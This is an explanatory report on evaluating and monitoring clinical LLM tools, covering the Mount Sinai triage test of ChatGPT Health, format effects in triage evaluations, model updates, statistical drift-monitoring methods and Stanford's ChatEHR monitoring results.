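In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the results of earlier studies and found that clinicians working with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. Using an LLM improved the quality of documentation, but the rate of factual errors remained high, at about 26% to 36%. Together, the three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. The researchers consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

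Those error rates are averages, so they don't show whether the mistakes affect some patients more than others. Ambient scribes need their own test for this because they start from speech. If the speech recognition software mishears patients with a particular accent more often, the LLM receives a worse transcript and may write a worse note, even if it treats all transcripts alike. A counterfactual audit that edits the transcript would miss this. An auditor could instead ask people with different accents and first languages to record the same consultation, then compare the errors and omissions in the resulting notes.

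When a language model drafts replies to patients, a clinician can edit each draft before sending it, so an auditor should compare both the drafts and the sent messages across patient groups. If the drafts for one group are curter, careful clinicians may correct them, while busy ones may send them unchanged. A test before release can measure differences in the drafts, but the hospital needs a trial with its own staff or, later, its logs to measure differences in the sent messages.

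### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). From January 9 to 11, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested the product through the same web page the public uses.

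*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test based on 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added data such as vital signs or laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which combined two races and two genders, with or without a remark that could sway the judgement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and with or without a barrier to care such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each variant, giving 960 answers. Three physicians set the correct levels using clinical guidelines.

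Half the vignettes had a single correct level. The results for these were:

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 2 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% figure, which attracted the most attention, comes from only two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health underrated in 28 of 32 answers. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin, which it underrated in 5 of 32. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers about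 these. Across all six conditions, it underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often it fails real users, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

The test found no statistically significant difference by race or sex. Among the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 white patients. The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16. The odds ratio for race was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of being underrated could have been anywhere from about half as high for Black patients as for white patients to more than seven times as high. The researchers acknowledged in the review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that this result does not demonstrate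 equity.

Of the 35 underrated answers in this comparison, 28 came from the asthma scenario, where ChatGPT Health gave the wrong level almost regardless of who the patient was. That left little room for race or sex to make a difference. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients and described white patients just as "a man" or "a woman". Aljohani and colleagues found that adding almost any detail to a prompt could change a model's answer, so even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to race.

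The remark that could sway the advice had a clear effect only in the 30 vignettes where two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of answers with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it, and about half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Huang and colleagues similarly found that judgemental wording mattered more than demographic labels.

The team also checked whether an alert with a crisis line appeared when users mentioned suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the alert appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also contained medical data. In Mount Sinai's press release, Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts suggest that they were erratic rather than inverted, since the alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers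 (17%) when the user had identified a method and 25 of 128 (20%) when the user had not. Either pattern is a serious fault because the users at highest risk should have seen the alert reliably.

### Repeating the test in other formats

The Mount Sinai team told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such instructions affect the result. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the race, remark and barrier variants, on six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the cases in the style of a patient's message, and a physician checked that the medical content had not changed. When the models answered in free text, two AI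 judges converted the answers into letters.

The table shows how often the models underrated the four vignettes of asthma and ketoacidosis.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 21% |

All the underrated free-text answers to the patient-style messages recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or they could not measure them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and often chose the second. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered them safe.

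Changing the answer format did not always shift the results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it wrote freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the case right every time in both formats. As with the questions about opioid supply, auditors should try more than one format.

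These results don't refute the original findings about ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't test because it was unavailable in their region. They tested only models they could reach through an API. Their 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, which covered all 16 variants of each vignette. On the four plain versions alone, ChatGPT Health had underrated one. The original failures were also not unique to ChatGPT Health. When the researchers ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma answers and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis answers.

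In free text, 60% of the models' answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this a reasonable first turn in a conversation and recommend tests with scripted patient replies. Such tests would be an improvement, but conditional advice works only if the patient follows it correctly, and the Oxford results give reason to doubt that many would. For example, a patient who reads "get seen today" and skips the sentence about ketones may wait until the evening.

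On the 60 plain vignettes, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level in 80.0% of cases and the six bare models averaged 81.8%, so testing only the bare models would have given about the right average for the product. But the crisis alerts are a feature of the product, so an audit of a bare model would have missed their failures. Smaller differences in configuration can matter too, as with the two copies of Gemma 3 12B in the pain audit.

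This is the easiest of the four gaps for a hospital to close before release. The hospital can require the vendor to provide the exact product, with its prompt, settings and safety features, and then test it on data from its own patients, since results can vary widely between hospitals, as they did for the Epic sepsis model. Outside researchers usually have to wait for the launch. The Mount Sinai team started two days after it, when the public was already using the product.

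### Updates after release

The Mount Sinai team may have tested more than one version of the model. It ran the textbook emergencies on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between. The model missed asthma attacks but recognised strokes, probably because the strokes were more obvious emergencies, though an update could have contributed.

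Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions from four model families on the same psychiatric cases. The table shows the change in percentage points from the older version to the newer one.

| Versions | Overall accuracy | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
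| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergency cases, so a change of 7.1 points amounts to two cases and could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy also fell only slightly, by six cases out of 112 for Claude Sonnet and three for GPT-5. These results are weak evidence that any of the updates made triage worse. Gemini's gain of 28 cases is much harder to explain by chance, and is good evidence that a new version can behave very differently from the old one. A hospital should look at emergencies separately, because Gemini's large gain in accuracy did not come with better recognition of them.

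Testing before release can't close this gap, because the later version doesn't exist yet. A hospital can prepare by keeping its test cases and labels and rerunning the tests whenever the system changes, but it has to know about the change. Mourão and Juliasse want contracts to require vendors to announce every new model or version, and hospitals to validate it before they continue using the system. Their proposal has not yet been tested in a hospital, and people who use a chatbot at home have no such contract.

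Rerunning the old version for comparison may also be impossible. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat a few failed runs from March, the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

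## Statistical methods for monitoring a deployed system

Rerunning old test cases can show whether an update has changed a system, but not whether the patients or their records have changed. To detect those changes, a hospital has to measure the system in use. Suppose a hospital's LLM summarises records for doctors taking over a patient's care. At launch, expert reviewers found no serious error or omission in 90% of the summaries they checked. If that figure is 86% a year later, the system may have got worse, or the reviewers' sample may have included more faulty summaries by chance.

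### Setting up a monitoring plan

A monitoring plan needs a quantity to measure, a baseline, a sampling plan, a statistical test and an action to take if the test raises an alarm. There is little evidence to guide these choices. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 publications on monitoring methods and found only nine that reported testing or using a method in a clinic. Most described common measures such as sensitivity and predictive value, with few arguments for choosing them.

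Monitoring the wrong quantity can produce false alarms. In the earlier triage example, the predictive value was 67% when 20% of patients were urgent and 47% when 10% were. A hospital monitoring it would see that 20-point fall if the share of urgent patients halved, even though the system was as good as before. One publication in the review divides predictive value by prevalence to correct for this, but here that ratio would rise from 3.3 to 4.7, wrongly suggesting an improvement. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

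A system can also stop being useful while it remains accurate, for instance because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that hospitals also track outcomes such as deaths and length of stay. These outcomes are slow to change, and without a comparison group hospitals can't tell whether the AI caused the change.

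The baseline should be measured on the hospital's own patients soon after launch. The first model at the British Columbia Cancer Registry was 98% accurate for reportable tumours on test data but 85% accurate in use. If the registry had used the test figure as its baseline, it would have wrongly recorded a 13-point decline.

The sampling plan sets how many cases reviewers check, how often, and how they choose them. The statistical test sets how large a difference triggers a warning. After a warning, someone has to find the cause and fix it. For predictive models, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with a simple adjustment of the risk estimates, then partly or fully retraining the model if necessary. A hospital that uses an LLM through a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt, add a human check, ask for the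 previous version or switch the tool off.

### What can change

Let X be the information a system receives, Y the correct label and f the system itself. A change in any of them, or in how they are related, can affect performance.

The mix of cases, P(X), can change, for example when a hospital opens a stroke unit and its LLM starts to receive longer records. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this covariate shift if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Performance may fall, rise or stay the same. They call it label shift when an outcome becomes more or less common but the patients who have it look the same as before, such as when flu cases rise in winter but the symptoms of flu don't change.

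Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and labels. In 2016, for example, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ damage, so the same patient record could be labeled as sepsis under one definition but not the other. According to Fosset and colleagues, models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers tested them against the new one.

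Finally, the model f can change. Dolin and colleagues' formulas compare one fixed model on old and new data, which suits many predictive tools. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, excluded systems with frequent retraining or threshold changes so that deliberate modifications would not be mistaken for decay. A hospital monitoring an LLM can't exclude updates, so it should log the version, prompt and settings with every answer.

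Testing the LLM on a fixed set of old records helps separate these causes. If scores fall on both the fixed set and live records, the system has probably changed or the reviewers have become stricter. If they fall only on live records, the hospital should first check for changes in its patients and record-keeping. It should also run the fixed set several times at launch to measure the instability floor, which is how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

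### Comparing old and new data

Hospitals can test for a change in inputs without any labels. A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between the old and new data would be if both came from the same distribution. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Applied to age, it computes the share of patients below each age in both samples and takes the largest gap. If 40% of patients in the old sample and 55% in the new one are under 60, and no other age has a larger gap, the result is 0.15. With 200 patients in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.136 only 5% of the time, so this difference would count as significant.

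With 20,000 patients in each sample, a gap of 0.014 would be statistically significant. A busy hospital will therefore find many significant changes that don't affect patient care. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between such changes and actual performance highly unpredictable. Input tests are most useful for catching broken data, such as laboratory results that suddenly arrive in different units.

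Testing each variable separately can miss a change in the relationships between variables. Dolin and colleagues list tests that compare many variables at once, such as maximum mean discrepancy, but these need more data as the number of variables grows. Choosing a good test for data with many variables remains an open problem.

None of these tests can detect concept drift if the inputs look the same as before. For that, the hospital needs labels.

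### Control charts and repeated looks

A control chart plots a running statistic against a limit, and staff investigate when the statistic crosses it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to pick up small, persistent changes. For the summarising tool, let e be 1 if a summary has a serious error and 0 if not. After each reviewed summary, the hospital updates a total S:

new S = max(0, old S + e − 0.125).

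The 0.125 is halfway between the original error rate of 10% and the 15% rate the hospital wants to detect. An error adds 0.875 and a good summary subtracts 0.125, so seven good summaries cancel one error. At a 10% error rate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. At 15%, it rises by an average of 0.025 per summary, or 5 over 200 summaries. The hospital doesn't have to guess when the decline began, because the total restarts from zero whenever the good results outweigh the bad.

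With a lower limit, the chart detects declines sooner but raises more false alarms. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) set the limit so that a system that had not deteriorated had a 10% chance of causing at least one false alarm over 4,000 patients.

An ordinary significance test is designed to be run once, and repeating it raises the chance of a false alarm. If each monthly test uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. A hospital that tests ten patient groups every month should expect about six false alarms a year. If staff keep adding cases and rerun the test after each one, they will eventually get a significant result even if nothing has changed.

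Sequential tests avoid this by using stricter limits that cover the whole monitoring period. For hospitals that track many quantities at once, Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false. Both approaches take longer to detect a real decline than a test with a looser limit.

### What 200 records a quarter can detect

As a simple rule, the hospital could review 200 summaries each quarter and raise an alert if their accuracy is more than five percentage points below the 90% baseline. The number of good summaries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. The alert goes off in only about 1% of quarters if the system's true accuracy stays at 90%, and in about 45% if it falls to 85%.

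The rule misses more than half of these falls because its threshold is the same size as the fall. When true accuracy is 85%, the measured figure is about as likely to land above 85% as below it, and more records would not change that. A three-point threshold would detect the fall in about 75% of quarters, with false alarms in about 7%.

The results are much worse for a small group of patients. If 20 of the 200 summaries belong to patients who need an interpreter, the five-point rule triggers an alert for that group when four or more of those 20 summaries have a serious error. The table shows the results for 20 records and how pooling more records improves them.

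| Records from the group | Alert with accuracy still at 90% | Alert after a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one quarter) | 13% | 35% |
| 80 (four quarters) | 5% | 42% |
| 200 (one quarter at ten similar hospitals) | 1% | 45% |

With 20 records a quarter and no decline, the group has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the hospital follows five such groups, it will get at least one false alarm in about half of quarters. Staff who investigate these alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them.

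An alert for one group is evidence of bias only if the system serves that group worse than others. That comparison is noisy too. If true accuracy is 90% for both the 20 patients and the other 180, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. An audit this small can't establish that the system treats the groups equally, even if it raises no alerts.

Small groups are worth checking separately, because the overall figure can hide a large drop in accuracy for one group. If accuracy drops to 70% for a group of 20 patients and stays at 90% for everyone else, the overall alert goes off in only about 8% of quarters, but the group's own alert goes off in 89%.

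The hospital would need about 250 records from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 20 records a quarter, collecting them would take more than three years. The vendor may have replaced the model several times by then, so the records would come from several different systems. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the group's baseline accuracy exactly, but 18 good summaries out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

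Ten similar hospitals could together collect 250 records in about four months. But the same software can perform differently at each hospital, as the Epic sepsis model did. Each hospital should therefore be compared with its own baseline before the changes are combined. Pooling can also hide a local fault, since a five-point fall at one of ten equally large hospitals lowers the combined figure by only half a point.

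*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a way to monitor AI across two sites within their data governance rules. The service tracked the inputs, the AI's predictions and how often human readers agreed with them, without continuous labelling. The test was a simulation using past cases and four readers per site, so it provides little evidence of how well the approach works in live care.

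If the hospital has more than 20 patients from the group each quarter, the simplest improvement is to review more of their records. Reviewing 100 records from the group and 100 from everyone else takes no more expert time and gives a much better comparison.

### Getting more from few labels

The label for a predictive tool may arrive weeks later or never, and checking a summary requires someone to read the whole record. One response is to use a substitute label. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and early outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A substitute's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the real outcome, and that link can weaken over time. Billing codes were also part of the problem with the Epic sepsis model.

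Another response is to choose carefully which cases to label. Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries in a month, 100 of them from very long records, where errors are more likely. Reviewers check 50 of the summaries from long records and find ten serious errors, then check 50 of the other 900 and find one. The raw error rate is 11%, which is too high because half the sample came from long records. Weighting each group by its share of the month's summaries gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Reviewers who check only suspicious cases can't estimate the overall rate, even if they find many errors.

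Dolin and colleagues point to newer tests that choose the most informative cases to label while controlling the false-alarm rate. They also suggest recording whether each prediction was correct and testing whether the distribution of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed. This can reveal a decline in one group even when an improvement in another keeps the average unchanged.

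They would then search for the group, above a minimum size, with the largest fall in performance. This is a good way to find problems nobody thought of, but a search through hundreds of groups will nearly always find one that looks bad by chance. The hospital should therefore confirm the finding on new cases, as with the deformed hips in the fracture audit.

### Disagreement as a warning: the brain-bleed monitor

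A hospital can also run several other models on the same case and treat disagreement as a warning. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this at Stanford for a commercial product that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. They trained five image models on 18,370 scans from a public collection to do the same job. The method needs only the product's answers, not its weights.

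The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 other scans:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong in 35% of the scans where at least one of the five models disagreed with it and in 9% of those where all five agreed, so disagreement clearly helps identify errors. But the 138 errors that all five models shared, which Fang and colleagues describe as a small percentage of all scans, make up 23% of the product's errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or other features that looked like blood. In these cases, full agreement could make a radiologist more confident in a wrong answer.

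To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged a positive result only if at least three of the five models disagreed with it, and a negative result only if all five did. They then estimated how much accuracy would improve if radiologists corrected every flagged error, and how often radiologists would recheck a correct result. In the table, the gains are relative to the product's original accuracy.

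| Patients with a bleed | Positive results: accuracy gain | Positive results: false alarms | Negative results: accuracy gain | Negative results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) conclude in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that for negative results, false alarms often outweigh the benefit when bleeds are rare. They count a needless second look and a missed bleed as equally bad. At 5% prevalence, their figures imply roughly three or four needless checks for each missed bleed that a radiologist corrects, a ratio many hospitals would accept. The larger uncertainty is whether radiologists would correct every flagged error, which the study assumed but did not test.

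The researchers still needed thousands of labelled scans to train the monitor. According to the policy brief, it also performed differently by sex, age and race, so it could protect some patients better than others. Fang and colleagues suggest that a change in the usual level of agreement over weeks or months could reveal drift, but they did not test this.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A model can appear to be failing when clinicians act successfully on its warnings. Suppose it flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40 of them would do so with ordinary care. Clinicians arrange early follow-up appointments for the flagged patients, which prevent half of these readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so the measured predictive value is 20% instead of 40%, even though the model correctly identified the patients' risk.

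Conversely, if doctors give less treatment to patients who a model wrongly predicts will die, more of those patients may die, and the model will look accurate.

Retraining on such data can damage a good model by teaching it that high-risk patients usually do well. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts when patients on medical wards will deteriorate, since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) aimed to measure this risk before the hospital decided whether to retrain CHARTwatch. One model can also contaminate another's data. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a hospital had used a different model for kidney injury.

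Checking only the untreated patients doesn't solve the problem. As *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* explains, clinicians tend to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated ones are not representative.

Feng and colleagues examine three better approaches for the readmission model. The first assigns follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities. This gives the cleanest comparison, but a hospital could hardly withhold antibiotics at random from patients with suspected sepsis.

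Without randomisation, the hospital can estimate how likely each patient was to get follow-up and weight the results accordingly. If only 20% of a certain kind of patient went without follow-up, each patient in that 20% counts five times. The method fails if every patient of that kind got follow-up, which becomes more likely as clinicians come to trust the model. It also requires the records to contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' decisions and the outcome, and nobody can verify that they do.

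The third approach works with a model that predicts a separate risk for each treatment. The hospital compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the treatment they received, and looks for groups in which the predictions are too extreme. This avoids the weights but still depends on complete records. In simulations, it was consistently the most powerful of the methods that corrected for the effect of treatment. A simple chart that ignored this effect was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes among the slowest.

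Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals simulate several monitoring methods under plausible kinds of decline before choosing one. They also recommend telling users how quickly the chosen method detects problems and how often it raises false alarms. The advice is sensible, but few small hospitals have the statisticians to follow it.

Expert review of an LLM triage adviser avoids part of the problem, because a reviewer can judge whether the advice was right given the information the system had at the time, even if treatment later prevented the emergency. The reviewer should decide what the right advice was before seeing the outcome or the system's advice, because either could influence the decision.

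### Which methods work for free text

Dolin and colleagues leave LLMs out of their framework because monitoring is still unsolved even for predictive models. They note that LLMs add further difficulties, such as invented facts, changing prompts and answers that vary by chance. Much of the statistics still applies once someone has turned each answer into a number. Control charts work as well for serious errors in summaries as for wrong predictions, and the required sample sizes are the same if the reviewers are consistent.

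Hospitals can apply distribution tests to simple features of the output, such as the length of summaries or the share of patients whom a triage adviser sends to the emergency department. They can also convert whole texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare the embeddings of old and new texts. Such a test might show that the texts have changed, but not whether they have become worse.

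Disagreement among several LLMs could help reviewers choose which answers to read. This disagreement is harder to measure than disagreement about a brain scan, because two good summaries can use different words and include different minor details. The models may also make the same mistake, as the image models did in 138 scans.

A hospital can use an AI judge to score every output, then correct the judge's average using a random sample scored by experts. Suppose the judge flags serious errors in 12% of 10,000 summaries. Experts read a random sample of 200 summaries from the full set and find serious errors in 10%, while the judge flags 13% of the same 200. The judge's rate is three percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

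This simple correction improves precision only if the judge and the experts rarely disagree. If the true error rate is about 10%, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the experts' sample alone once they disagree on more than roughly 9% of answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, only 5% of GPT-4's answers were biased, but GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels on about 12% of the answers when it wrote critiques first. Adding its scores in this way would have made the estimate less precise.

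The hospital also has to make the correction separately for each patient group. If experts have labelled only 20 answers from a group, the correction for that group is very uncertain, even if the judge has scored thousands of answers.

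## What health systems found when they monitored their own AI

Few health systems have published results from monitoring an LLM in daily use. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions described ad hoc checks. An informatics chief at a large academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model at least once a year. Stanford Health Care in California has gone much further and published its methods and some results.

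### Stanford's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors predictive models and LLMs. Staff check system integrity (whether the software runs and receives the right data), performance (whether its output stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). Each system needs a plan that states what to measure, when to review it, and who must do what if the figures change.

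Stanford runs its LLM tools on ChatEHR, a platform it built to give language models access to a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automated tools and a chat window for clinicians. One tool looks for hospital patients who might be suitable for hospice, which is care for people near the end of life. In their feedback, clinicians agreed with 81% of its suggestions, but they referred only 20% of the patients they had confirmed as suitable to inpatient hospice care. This doesn't prove that the tool failed, since Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit and some patients may have preferred other care, but it does show why a hospital should measure a tool's impact separately from its accuracy.

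To monitor system integrity, the software logs errors and delays. Staff also periodically re-extract the records of some test patients and compare them with the originals. The comparison can reveal a broken data feed even if the LLM itself works as before.

### A monitoring plan for a referral tool

In *Trust but verify*, a talk about Stanford's LLMs, Keyes (2025) described the plan for a tool that suggests which patients should see a specialist. The LLM receives the patient's notes and the criteria for an appointment, then returns a recommendation with evidence from the record. A clinician decides whether to refer the patient, and the software records whether the clinician agreed. The table combines this plan with the rules that Shah, Ambers and colleagues give for all the automated tools.

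| Part of the plan | What Stanford does |
|---|---|
| Measure | Tracks how often clinicians disagree with the LLM |
| Review date | Follows the disagreement rate over time, and reruns a set of expert-labelled cases whenever the model's maker updates or withdraws the model |
| Responsible | The data science team |
| Action | Looks for the cause, such as a change in how clinicians write notes, then corrects the prompt or changes the model |

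Keyes gives no fixed interval for reviewing the disagreement rate and no threshold at which the team must step in, so a hospital that copies the plan has to choose both. Suppose clinicians normally disagree with 21% of recommendations and rate 200 a month. If the team reviews the rate monthly and investigates whenever it exceeds 27%, it will have a false alarm in about 1% or 2% of months. If the underlying rate rises to 30%, the team will notice in about 80% of the months it stays there.

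### When clinicians and the tool disagree

A rise in disagreement can also mean that clinicians are making more mistakes. Stanford's tool for surgical patients shows why this matters. Hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care, help surgeons look after patients with complicated medical problems. The tool uses OpenAI's o3-mini to read the notes on the next day's patients and flag those who need this help. *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage* (Wang, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) followed the tool from September 2025 to February 2026. In that time the tool assessed 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582, and physicians recorded their own decision for 1,077.

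In live use, the tool had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 74% when measured against physicians' decisions. Its specificity had been at least 95% in tests on 232 past cases before release. Much of this drop could come from the labels. Before release, three reviewers had agreed on the right answer for each case, while the labels in live use were the quick decisions of working physicians. When the researchers compared such routine decisions with the reviewers' labels, physicians had identified only 55% of the eligible patients.

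Physicians rejected 203 flags, most often because they thought the patient's condition was not complex enough. The researchers checked 15 of these patients whom the hospitalists never saw, and six clearly met the criteria. Physicians rejected other flags for practical reasons; for example, 30 patients were unsuitable because of the level of care they needed, often a planned stay in intensive care, which the hospitalists don't cover.

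The tool also did not flag 19 patients whom a physician wanted to include. The researchers blamed the LLM for only two of these cases. Seven were due to incomplete written criteria, and several others were physicians' mistakes. Investigating the causes was worthwhile because a new model would have fixed few of these errors.

The 94% sensitivity is probably too high because, judging from the published rates, physicians rated about 31% of flagged cases but only 13% of unflagged ones. Any patients the tool missed would be among the unflagged cases. If the rated cases are typical of each group, weighting the groups by their actual sizes lowers the sensitivity to about 86% and raises the specificity to about 87%. The tool automatically excludes most outpatient surgery, so the unrated cases may have been easier and the true sensitivity could be higher than 86%.

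The researchers kept the prompt fixed throughout the study. They propose adding checks for planned intensive care and for patients cared for by an outside group of doctors, but have not shown how much these checks would help.

### Errors in summaries

The chat window is harder to monitor than the automated tools because clinicians can ask it anything. Shah, Ambers and colleagues sorted the questions from its first three months into 849 kinds of task. Summaries were the most common request, so the team used an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare 719 summaries with the patients' records.

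The judge found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 were inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. The average in a July 2025 pilot was similar, at 2.49. When people reviewed errors from the pilot, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, and actions attributed to the wrong person.

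These counts depend on the judge and on the search that supplies it with evidence. The software gives the judge up to 200 passages from the record for each part of a summary. If the search misses the passage that supports a true statement, that statement can be counted as a hallucination. The method also does not count omissions.

Keyes described a similar check, a report for August 2025 that compared three models across Stanford's LLM tools. GPT-4o mini, which Keyes called a bit dated by then, invented facts much more often than the other two. The team recommended replacing that model but did not recommend shutting down any of the tools. GPT-4o mini had also done poorly in tests of the surgical tool before release, when it found only 23% of eligible patients.

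No hospital can write a separate test for each of hundreds of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring a model's general capabilities across the tools that use them. If several tools summarise records, for instance, staff could look for the same fault in all of them. This would save work and might reveal a problem too rare to notice in any one tool. But a hospital would still need to check important tasks separately, because an omission that is harmless in a billing summary could be dangerous in a handover.

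### What monitoring costs at Stanford

The chat window costs Stanford about $1,500 a month in LLM fees, not counting the staff who build the tests, read the logs and investigate errors. Shah, Ambers and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR as a whole saves $6 million in its first year. The chat window would save about $2.2 million a year if each question saves a clinician ten minutes, which the team assumed and did not measure.

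Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring could be an obstacle for health systems with fewer resources. Stanford can collect expert labels cheaply because its users are clinicians, and Keyes suggested that a hospital can more or less require them to give feedback in return for the tools. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, has doubts about the economics of medical AI. Scientific American quoted him asking whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised its cost by 20%.

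### Who gives feedback

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and hospitals can collect these ratings at almost no cost. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied these ratings for an LLM inside the health record at an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users had 74,729 interactions with it and rated 1,196, or 1.6%. After the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete data and deliberate tests, 878 ratings remained.

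They trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the LLM answered, whether the user would reject the answer. The model used the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two LLMs would respond. Over 19 weeks of new data, its AUROC (another name for the AUC used to judge the sepsis model) was 0.719, meaning that a randomly chosen rejected answer had a higher predicted risk of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Using only the question, the model had an AUROC of about 0.62.

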